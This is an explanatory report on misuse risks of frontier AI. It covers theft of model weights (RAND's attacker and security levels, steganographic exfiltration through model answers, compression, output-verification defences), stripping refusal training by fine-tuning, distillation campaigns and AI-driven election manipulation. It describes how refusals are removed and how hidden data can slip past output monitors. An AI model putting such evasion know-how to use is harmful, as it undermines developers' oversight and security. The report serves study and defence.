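# Misuse risks of frontier AI: theft of model weights and AI-driven election manipulation

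## The two risks and the steps each one needs

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the best that existed when their developers built them. They write text and software, answer technical questions, and generate images, sound and video. Misuse means deliberately using these abilities to cause harm, as distinct from accidents and from systems that escape their developers' control. In one form of misuse, a state steals a frontier model from its developer and adapts it to break into computer systems. In another, political parties, governments or their supporters manipulate elections with generated content or with chatbots that argue with voters one at a time.

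The two risks have little in common technically. Preventing weight theft means guarding a file, while election manipulation requires no theft, since the tools are on sale or free to download. But in both cases much has to happen between having the tool and causing harm, and people were already causing these harms before AI.

### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a very long list of numbers that contains everything the model learned in training, from French grammar to chemistry. A copy of the list works as well as the original.

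The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained that anyone who wants to reproduce a model's weights needs the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into them. Someone with a copy needs only the architecture (the plan of how the units connect, which a thief might infer from the weights) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those are 2024 prices, but making a frontier model still costs vastly more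 than using a copy.

Whether outsiders can get a copy of a model depends on how the developer releases it. A closed model stays on machines the developer controls. Customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface, usually for a fee, and get back only the answers. The developer can therefore see requests, filter them and ban accounts. Some developers also let customers adjust a closed model through the service, within set limits, without giving them the weights.

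An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper: some companies control every conversation with the helper, while others let people take it home. "Open source" is a stricter term that normally requires the training code and data as well, which most open-weight releases leave out. Researchers can inspect an open-weight model, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. But the developer can no longer see how people use it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people have already downloaded.

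### Changing a model, and copying one without the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does or which requests it refuses. It needs far less computing power than the original training because the model already has general abilities. For example, if a model can answer general questions about door locks, a lock manufacturer could fine-tune it on the company's service manuals so that it can answer questions about the company's products.

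Refusal training uses the same process to make a model decline harmful requests. The developer rewards suitable answers and penalises unsuitable ones until, for example, the model helps someone who is locked out of her own house but refuses to help someone break into a neighbour's. Because this training works by changing the weights, anyone who has them can change the behaviour again. Closed services add safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, but a thief who takes only the weights avoids these.

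Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A competitor could use an ordinary account to ask the manufacturer's model many questions about locks, then train a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model learns much of the skill without the competitor ever having access to the weights, but it can learn only what the answers show.

### From a stolen file to a stronger attack

For theft to increase a state's power to attack computer systems, five things have to go right.

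1. The state obtains the weights. It might break into the company's network, work through an employee or compromise a supplier. Frontier weights take up terabytes, according to RAND, which makes copying them easier to notice. On the other hand, the company cannot lock them in a vault, because its service uses them whenever a customer asks something. RAND grades attackers in five classes, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states, and defences in five levels to match.

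2. It runs the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a matter for well-resourced actors. That hurdle stops most criminals. A state with data centres and engineers of its own clears it much more easily.

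3. It removes the refusals. The comparison in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) is with the knobs and dials of a machine: anyone who can reach them can turn them. People do this routinely with open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name of one common method. That is a count of listings, and it says nothing about who uses them or for what.

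4. It adds cyber skill, by fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks. This may matter less as general models become better programmers, since the ability that finds a flaw in order to repair it also finds it in order to exploit it. It may matter more where the developer has kept harmful material out of the training data, because the thief then has to supply missing knowledge as well as undo a trained habit.

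5. It gains more than it would have had anyway. The state could have used an open-weight model, distilled a closed one, or simply opened accounts under false names.

The last of these is easy to forget, but much of the argument about theft depends on it. The routes differ in the ability they require and in who can interfere with them.

| Route | Ability | Who can watch the user or cut the user off | Refusals |
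|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a closed service | Frontier, minus whatever the developer keeps from ordinary customers | The developer | Remain, though users sometimes get round them |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Usually somewhat behind the frontier | Nobody | The user can remove them |
| Distilled copy | Part of the original's ability | The developer while the copier collects answers, nobody afterwards | The copier decides |
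| Stolen frontier weights | The whole of the model's ability | Nobody | The thief can remove them |

So theft gives an attacker the strongest model without supervision, which no other route quite does. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, says that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the lag stays that short, a stolen model keeps its advantage for months, perhaps a year, before the thief needs a newer one. However, some developers offer certain products in sensitive fields, such as cyber security, only to vetted organisations. Further restrictions of this kind would increase the advantage of stolen weights over an ordinary account.

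The steps are not independent, because a state that can break into a frontier developer very probably also has the hardware and the engineers. If they were independent, five steps with an even chance each would leave the thief about a 3% chance of completing them all. Multiplying the probabilities this way would understate the danger from the most capable attackers. Weaker attackers might fail at several points, so the number of steps does protect against them.

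### From generated content to a changed result

Manipulating an election with AI takes four steps. The first is producing the content, such as articles, comments, a cloned voice, a deepfake (realistic generated or altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not), or a chatbot that holds a conversation. AI most plainly helps here, because generating the hundredth version of a message costs almost nothing.

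The content then has to reach voters. Bengio and colleagues observe that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. AI does not supply an audience, so a campaign still needs advertising money, followers, phone numbers, or a network of false accounts that the platforms fail to remove. An influence operation, meaning an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, must also avoid exposure while it seeks attention. Chatbots could change this if voters ask a popular assistant about the candidates, because whoever controls the assistant already has the audience.

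Next, the message has to change a voter's beliefs, their vote or their decision to turn out, and changing one need not change the others. A voter may come to agree with a party on housing and still vote against it. A false message about the polling date can keep a voter at home without changing their political opinions. Any change also has to last until polling day.

Finally, enough people must move in the same direction, which is difficult when rival campaigns offset each other. Suppose, hypothetically, that one campaign's chatbot talks to a million voters and gains 20,000 votes (2%) from people who would otherwise not have voted. If a rival's chatbot reaches another million and gains 15,000 (1.5%), the net effect is 5,000 votes. That could decide a close district but would not change the result in a safe one.

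Harm can occur without all four steps. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that manipulative content wears down public trust in information generally, which could happen even if no election result changed. They also distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the line is. The distinction matters for elections because an experiment can measure whether a chatbot influenced people far more easily than whether it did so fairly.

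### What AI adds

Hackers used automated tools to find software flaws long before language models existed, and propagandists already used doctored photographs, paid commenters and bulk mail. Assessing either risk therefore means asking how much more a person or group achieves with a given AI system than with the next best means they have. This difference is usually called uplift.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing the risks of open-weight models that also works well for weight theft and election manipulation. The analyst names the threat and the actor, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the new model, looks for evidence that the model adds risk (its "marginal" risk), asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A stolen frontier model looks formidable compared with having no language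 models at all, but it may look like a modest improvement on a recent open-weight model.

A serious objection to judging everything this way is that small increases can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each new model adds only a little to the one before, each passes the test, yet the total still grows large. The remedy is to compare each new model with an older baseline as well as the latest one. AI can also provide uplift without making anything new possible. A propagandist whose AI writes no better than his staff did, but in thirty languages and at a hundredth of the cost, has gained something if writing was what held him back, but very little if the obstacle was finding an audience.

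### The evidence, and where each kind is weak

Expert judgement is mainly evidence about whether a state could obtain the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no record of successes and failures to count. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and asked how feasible various kinds of attack were for each class of attacker. Its scores are rough averages, most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and they disagreed sharply on some points. The main weakness is that nobody can check the answers against real events. Some of the people best placed to know also work for the companies whose defences are being assessed.

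Researchers can calculate how long a file of a given size takes to leave a network, what hardware a stolen model needs, and how many votes a given shift in opinion would produce. These calculations usually combine sound arithmetic with unreliable inputs. For instance, developers often keep the size of their models secret, so RAND had to rely on an outside estimate for GPT-4.

Controlled experiments are the natural way to study removing refusals, adding cyber skill and changing opinions. An uplift study, for example, compares people who have an AI system with people who have only, say, the internet. If people are randomly assigned to the groups, researchers can attribute a difference between them to the AI system. It is uncertain whether the same difference would appear outside the laboratory. Cyber tests mostly measure isolated skills rather than whole attacks. Participants in persuasion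 experiments read or listen because the researchers ask them to, usually report their own opinions, and lose nothing by changing them. Voters, by contrast, can scroll past a message and also hear the other side. Researchers cannot ethically manipulate a real election to test whether the results hold there. Results also age quickly, because a model's successor is already in use by the time a study of the model appears.

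Counts measure how much AI content circulated in a real campaign, or how often fact-checkers encountered it. They are the best check on whether the content reached voters, but they depend on recognising it as AI-generated. Detection tools have limited success, and Tse and colleagues point out that people who run open-weight models themselves can remove any labelling. Counts also don't measure how the content affected people.

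Case reports describe particular breaches, hacking campaigns and influence operations, and often come from the company whose product the attackers used. They prove that an incident happened outside the laboratory, but rarely that AI made the difference, because the same group might have managed without it and a rise in reports may only mean that investigators are looking harder. The reports also overrepresent misuse of closed models, because a company that runs one can examine its customers' accounts, while an attacker running open or stolen weights on private machines leaves no such record.

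## Expert assessments and calculations of weight theft

Researchers have no confirmed theft of frontier weights to study, so they have relied on expert opinion and on calculations of how fast a thief could move such a large file out of a network without being noticed.

### How RAND graded attackers and defences

Later researchers use the grading scale from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 14 people from frontier companies, eight of them senior security staff, as well as six national security officials who specialise in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, two insider-threat specialists and four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies.

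The researchers sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. They then listed 38 methods of reaching the weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND showed them the provisional scores, took their corrections and then held workshops where they could debate with one another.

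RAND derived the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the scores. If a class of attacker scored above the minimum for some method, the matching level must include a defence against that method. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation, for instance by adding overlapping defences in case one fails.

| Class | Size of a single operation | Matching level and what it should stop |
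|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
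| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and powers of interception | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations |

A company reaches SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and ordinary protections such as multi-factor login. SL2 requires good practice everywhere. The company stores weights only on servers, tracks the copies and brings in outsiders to test its defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 the company keeps the weights in a few tightly restricted places, and even authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult.

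RAND proposed defending against the most capable states with physical limits on outgoing data, special hardware that holds the weights and releases only answers, and completely isolated networks for research. It thought such measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. It also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from these states.

How much security a company needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, enough for 370 operations at the OC4 ceiling of $10 million. An OC5 operation can occupy a thousand specialists for years, so even the top cyber powers run only a handful. SL4 is a sensible aim for a company that expects to be one target among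 many, but it would not be enough if a government ranked the company's model among the few things it most wanted to steal.

### The 38 methods and their scores

RAND grouped the methods into nine categories. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the lowest and highest scores within each category for four of the five classes.

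| Category | Methods | What it covers | OC1 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software, including flaws its makers do not know about | 1–3 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracked or leaked passwords | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that decides who may enter | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
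| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less protected copies | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, copying a model through its answers | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Physical access | 7 | From planted devices to an armed break-in | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
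| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers and outside software | 1 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted recruits | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

The scores rise steeply from criminals to states. OC5 attackers received the top score for 20 of the 38 methods, OC4 attackers for nine, and OC3 attackers for two. The gap is widest for human intelligence, where amateurs and lone professionals scored 1 on each of the five methods and OC5 attackers scored 5.

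Some methods of stealing weights are realistic only for states. RAND counts eight in one part of its text and about a dozen in another, while its table lists nine, including planting a recruit in the company and an armed break-in. A company has to counter these by vetting its staff and guarding its buildings, because better software will not stop them. RAND warns that strong protection in one category does nothing against attacks in the others.

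The experts had to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, and a frontier developer ought to be better protected than that. They also had to count an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed several other methods to steal them. Both conditions make theft look easier than it would be at a well-defended company, so a score of 5 does not mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing the weights.

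However, each score covers only one operation, and a state can try again. If a method has a 30% chance of success (a score of 2) and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Attempts against a single company are probably not independent, since a defence that stops one may well stop the next.

### What the experts could not know

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about what attackers in categories OC1 to OC3 can do. They differed widely on physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, human intelligence, and what the most capable attackers, OC4 and OC5, can do. Most agreed only that the uncertainty about AI-specific methods was large. RAND describes an emerging consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk.

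RAND gives several reasons why the scores may be too low. States probably have methods that outside experts have never seen. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks known to them had never become public. A state can also reuse its tools, so each further operation costs much less than the first. RAND mostly considered theft by a foreign government, but an intelligence service could steal weights much more easily from companies on its own soil.

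The scores may also be too high. RAND threw out any opinion that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not use a method which that type had already used. This is reasonable, but it removes only opinions that underestimate attackers, because a lack of known cases cannot disprove a claim that an attack is easy. People who work in security may also see more danger than others do, though the company staff among them had some reason to play it down. Nobody can say which of these effects is larger.

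The study gives fairly good support for ranking attackers by capability and defences by how early a company needs them. It cannot show how often states try to steal weights or how likely a given company is to lose them in a given year. It dates from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the 38 attack methods (social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones) as liable to change very quickly.

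### Where the laboratories stand

Little public evidence shows which security level the frontier companies have reached. In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent measures, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, programmes against insider threats and realistic attacks by outside testers. It estimated that a company could carry out most of them within about a year, but reported that frontier companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively. RAND did not rate any company. However, SL3 includes some of these measures, such as restricted central storage and interfaces that resist copying, so the companies as a group had probably not fully reached SL3 at that time.

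Later statements are weaker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents its defence as a way to move from SL3 to SL4. That is a design goal, and inferring from it that companies were already at SL3 is a guess. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) states that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of a related scale. This is also a guess, as the word "might" indicates.

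None of these statements comes from an inspection of a company's systems. Companies have good reason to keep their security gaps secret, because a public list would help attackers, but this leaves outsiders relying on what the companies say. The companies' own commitments and the proposed SL5 standard are discussed later, with the other safeguards.

### Knowledge that cannot be locked up like a file

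A state that fails to get the weights might still steal the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, call this knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who learned several years' worth of these insights at once could save an enormous amount of computing power.

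Weights sit on servers, where a company can reduce the number of copies, but insights are spread over code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. An employee can give one away in a conversation or by leaving a screen in view. The earlier RAND study noted that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, which nobody can do with a trillion weights.

RAND rated human intelligence as out of reach for the two weakest classes of attacker trying to steal weights. For insights, the people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-technical methods highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. Much of the risk comes from the company's own carelessness, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference even though no one has targeted them.

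The study describes 44 attack methods and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker. The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that each person and system holds only part of the knowledge. The divisions become stricter at each level. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly standard good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff might work in isolated, shielded facilities, undergo vetting to government standards and accept limits on their travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

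Restrictions like these slow research down, because researchers learn by talking to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let each company decide which insights are worth restricting, and accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. Giving weights priority makes sense for the risk of stolen models being used in cyber attacks, because someone with the weights can run the model as soon as they have the hardware, whereas someone with the insights still has to pay for a training run. Someone with the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them.

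### Why size protects weights

A model with one trillion parameters (weights) takes up about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), if each parameter is stored in eight bits. If a thief broke into a server that runs the model and could smuggle out 1 GB a day, hidden in normal traffic, copying the whole model would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If the thief first compressed the file tenfold, the theft would take 100 days.

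The daily amount stays small only if the company limits it. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The company works out how much its customers need and sets the cap just above that. For text this can be very little, since a page of 500 words takes up about 3 kilobytes. A thief then cannot send the weights at full speed and has to compete with customers' answers for the available bandwidth. The thief must also be unable to change the cap, which is why RAND proposed physical limits on bandwidth as well as limits in software.

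Delay harms the thief in two ways. First, each extra day gives the company another chance to notice. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, a thief who needed 100 days would escape notice 37% of the time, and one who needed 1,000 days would escape notice about 0.004% of the time. Second, the model becomes outdated. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the frontier, a thief who takes two years ends up with a model worse than those available for free. The company therefore only has to make theft take longer than the model takes to lose its value.

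### How far compression shortens the theft

The tenfold compression in the example may be an underestimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves can compress weights much further than companies normally do. Companies that compress their models to save money need versions that work well immediately, and have usually stopped at about a fourfold reduction. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

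The researchers tested small open-weight models from the Qwen family. The smaller one has 1.5 billion parameters and originally scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the researchers cut its weights from 16 bits to 1.15 bits per parameter and then repaired it, it scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%. The repair consisted of training on a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount in the original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, no better than guessing, so the ability had survived in the compressed file and did not come from the repair.

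The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and at 3 bits it reached only 65.5%. It received a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the loss.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft of a model like GPT-4 would take. They assumed that:

- the thief already controls a server that runs the model and can read the weights, but cannot carry a disk out of the building;
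- the company inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data inside ordinary answers (a practice called steganography) and collect them through fake accounts;
- the model has 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB;
- up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users are fake, and up to a tenth of what each receives is hidden data;
- the thief compresses the model 32-fold;
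- the company has a fixed 0.1% chance of noticing on any day.

The length of the theft is the file size divided by the amount of data hidden each day. With ten pages of text per user, the fake accounts would collect 0.6 GB of hidden data a day, close to the 1 GB in the example above. The result depends heavily on what else the service sends. At the top of the assumed ranges, the times are as follows.

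| What each user receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

On these figures, a thief limited to text would have a 0.2% chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and an 83% chance with it. Images help the thief even more than compression does. A single image per user speeds up the theft about fifty-fold, because image files are much bigger than text. This suggests an inexpensive defence that Brown and colleagues also mention, which is to keep the servers that hold the language model's weights separate from those that assemble images, sound and video. Only a small amount of text would then need to leave the servers that hold the weights.

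Weights clearly compress much further when the thief can repair them later, but the 32-fold figure is less certain. It means half a bit per parameter, which is slightly more compression than the researchers tested on even the smallest model. Their claim that compression could reach 100-fold rests instead on the numerical distance between the original and compressed weights. That distance stayed small for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they did not test whether the model could still answer questions. Larger models did seem easier to compress, which would favour the thief, but GPT-4 as they describe it is more than 250 times the size of the largest model whose ability they measured.

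The estimate also leaves out some of the thief's difficulties. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of detection would probably rise with the thief's activity, and that compressing the weights takes computing work on the company's servers, which the company might notice. The tenfold reduction from one byte in the simple example is a safer assumption, because it leaves 0.8 bits per parameter, within the range they tested on the smallest model.

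Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed file only 3 to 10% larger. Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days should not fit together. They found that a thief could undo the change for a single layer with little computing, although restoring a whole model looked much harder.

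The most promising measure was a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records when and where the company made that copy. It took a tenth of a second to add, and the researchers could still read it after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark also does not prevent theft. It helps a company trace a leak if the stolen model turns up somewhere, but if a state runs the model only on its own secret machines, outsiders may never be able to examine it.

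### Checking outputs for hidden data

In this kind of theft, the stolen data is hidden in the model's own answers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, set out to measure how much data an answer could hide and to reduce that amount. Their method depends on how a language model writes, one token at a time. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed should therefore get almost the same answer. Small rounding differences between chips and programs cause occasional deviations, but in the experiments only about 2% of tokens could have come out differently.

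An honest server thus has very little freedom in choosing tokens, and a server can hide data in its output only where it has a choice. A dishonest server that may choose between two tokens can hide one bit in that choice, and one that may choose any token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hide almost 17 bits. If only one token is acceptable, it can hide nothing.

The check works as follows.

1. A gateway between the server and the customers records every request and answer, together with the seed and the version of the model.
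2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs each finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for every token, how likely an honest server with that seed would have been to produce it.
4. It flags the tokens that are too unlikely. If such a token was at least among the model's leading choices, the verification server marks it as suspicious, and otherwise as dangerous.
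5. The company adds up the flags by customer, request or machine. It can then slow down an account, isolate a server or ask a person to investigate. It can also hold answers back until they pass.

A thief who wants to avoid flags can use only tokens that would pass the check. The researchers count those tokens to get an upper limit on the hidden data, whatever method the thief uses to hide it. A thief can still ignore the flags and send data quickly, but then the company finds out.

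Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could be hidden data, which would make theft take more than 200 times as long. In their example, a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day could leak a 1 TB model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract puts it below 1%, but the list of contributions gives 0.01%. This hundredfold difference matters to a company that handles millions of answers a day, because people have to look into the alarms.

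Checking answers for hidden data appears to be inexpensive. Reading a finished answer takes less computing than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times or more. The company also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 12,500 would have the same chance of including at least a hundred. The larger expense is probably the separate server, which the company has to protect better than the server it checks.

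Rinberg and colleagues assume that the weights cannot be compressed. A tenfold compression would cut their 200-day estimate to 20 days. But they also assume that the thief collects every answer the service sends, whereas Brown and colleagues limit the thief to one user in 500. A real theft through the answers would therefore probably take longer than 20 days. The experiments covered only models that write text, not ones that produce images or sound.

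The 0.5% limit also requires that the verification server be honest, the records be complete and protected from tampering, and the choice of records be unpredictable. The thief must not be able to influence the seeds, because choosing them would be another way to send a message. Most importantly, the model's answers must be the only route by which weights can leave. Rinberg and colleagues exclude theft of the machines, uploads from a developer's laptop and signals leaked through timing or power use, and they state that the check cannot protect weights on its own.

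RAND gave a score of 5, for both OC4 and OC5 attackers, to finding a less protected copy of the data and to compromising a supplier's software or equipment. A state that found a model's outputs closely watched would try routes like these next, so checking outputs is most useful to a company that has already closed them.

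## Recorded breaches, leaks and large-scale copying of models

RAND's experts judged that capable states had a good chance of succeeding with many of the methods for reaching a model's weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights, but they knew of other break-ins at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

As of late November 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of one of its models. One company, which hosts and trains models for others, had confirmed that intruders reached weights of some kind.

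### The Fireworks breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI has more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company said in its first notice that it had no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or data sets. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later used it to reach those machines and run their own program.

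Fireworks revised its account on 9 November. The company confirmed that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are credentials such as access keys. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers.

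This breach is the closest thing to a confirmed weight theft, but it is far from the theft of a frontier model. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so some of the unfinished weights may well have been adaptations of models that anyone can download. Fireworks confirmed only that the intruders had access, not that they copied the files.

The attackers' motive also looks like money rather than a state's aims. Fireworks blamed a criminal group seeking money and linked the breaches to "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Greig cites Google investigators who saw this run up charges of more than $100,000 in one day. These criminals want access they can sell, and an unfinished model is of little use to them.

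The second breach did come through a supplier, a route that RAND's experts had rated highly.

### Two leaks, an intrusion and an insider

Complete model weights have leaked against developers' wishes, but the known cases began with someone who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan to download the full weights of every model in the family. The largest model takes up about 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

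In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. The public therefore got the weights of a capable model, but not Mistral's best.

Both leaks show how little control a developer has over model weights after sharing them. Meta demanded that websites remove the files, but copies had already spread. Neither leak tested a developer's defences against outsiders, because both companies had given the weights out themselves.

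Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees and board that spring but did not tell the public, because no customer data had been stolen and it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024.

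The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, involved an insider and a foreign state. From 2022 to 2023 he uploaded thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account while he was working with Chinese technology companies. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but contained no model weights. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

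Ding took algorithmic insights, and he needed no hacking skills to do it, as the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted would have expected.

### Copying models through their answers

Complaints about distillation allege copying on a much larger scale. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it requires only account access, not the weights. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude models.

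| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | How Anthropic traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
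| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill.

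Besides copying a model's answers, a company can have the model grade responses and use the grades as the reward when it trains its own model. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

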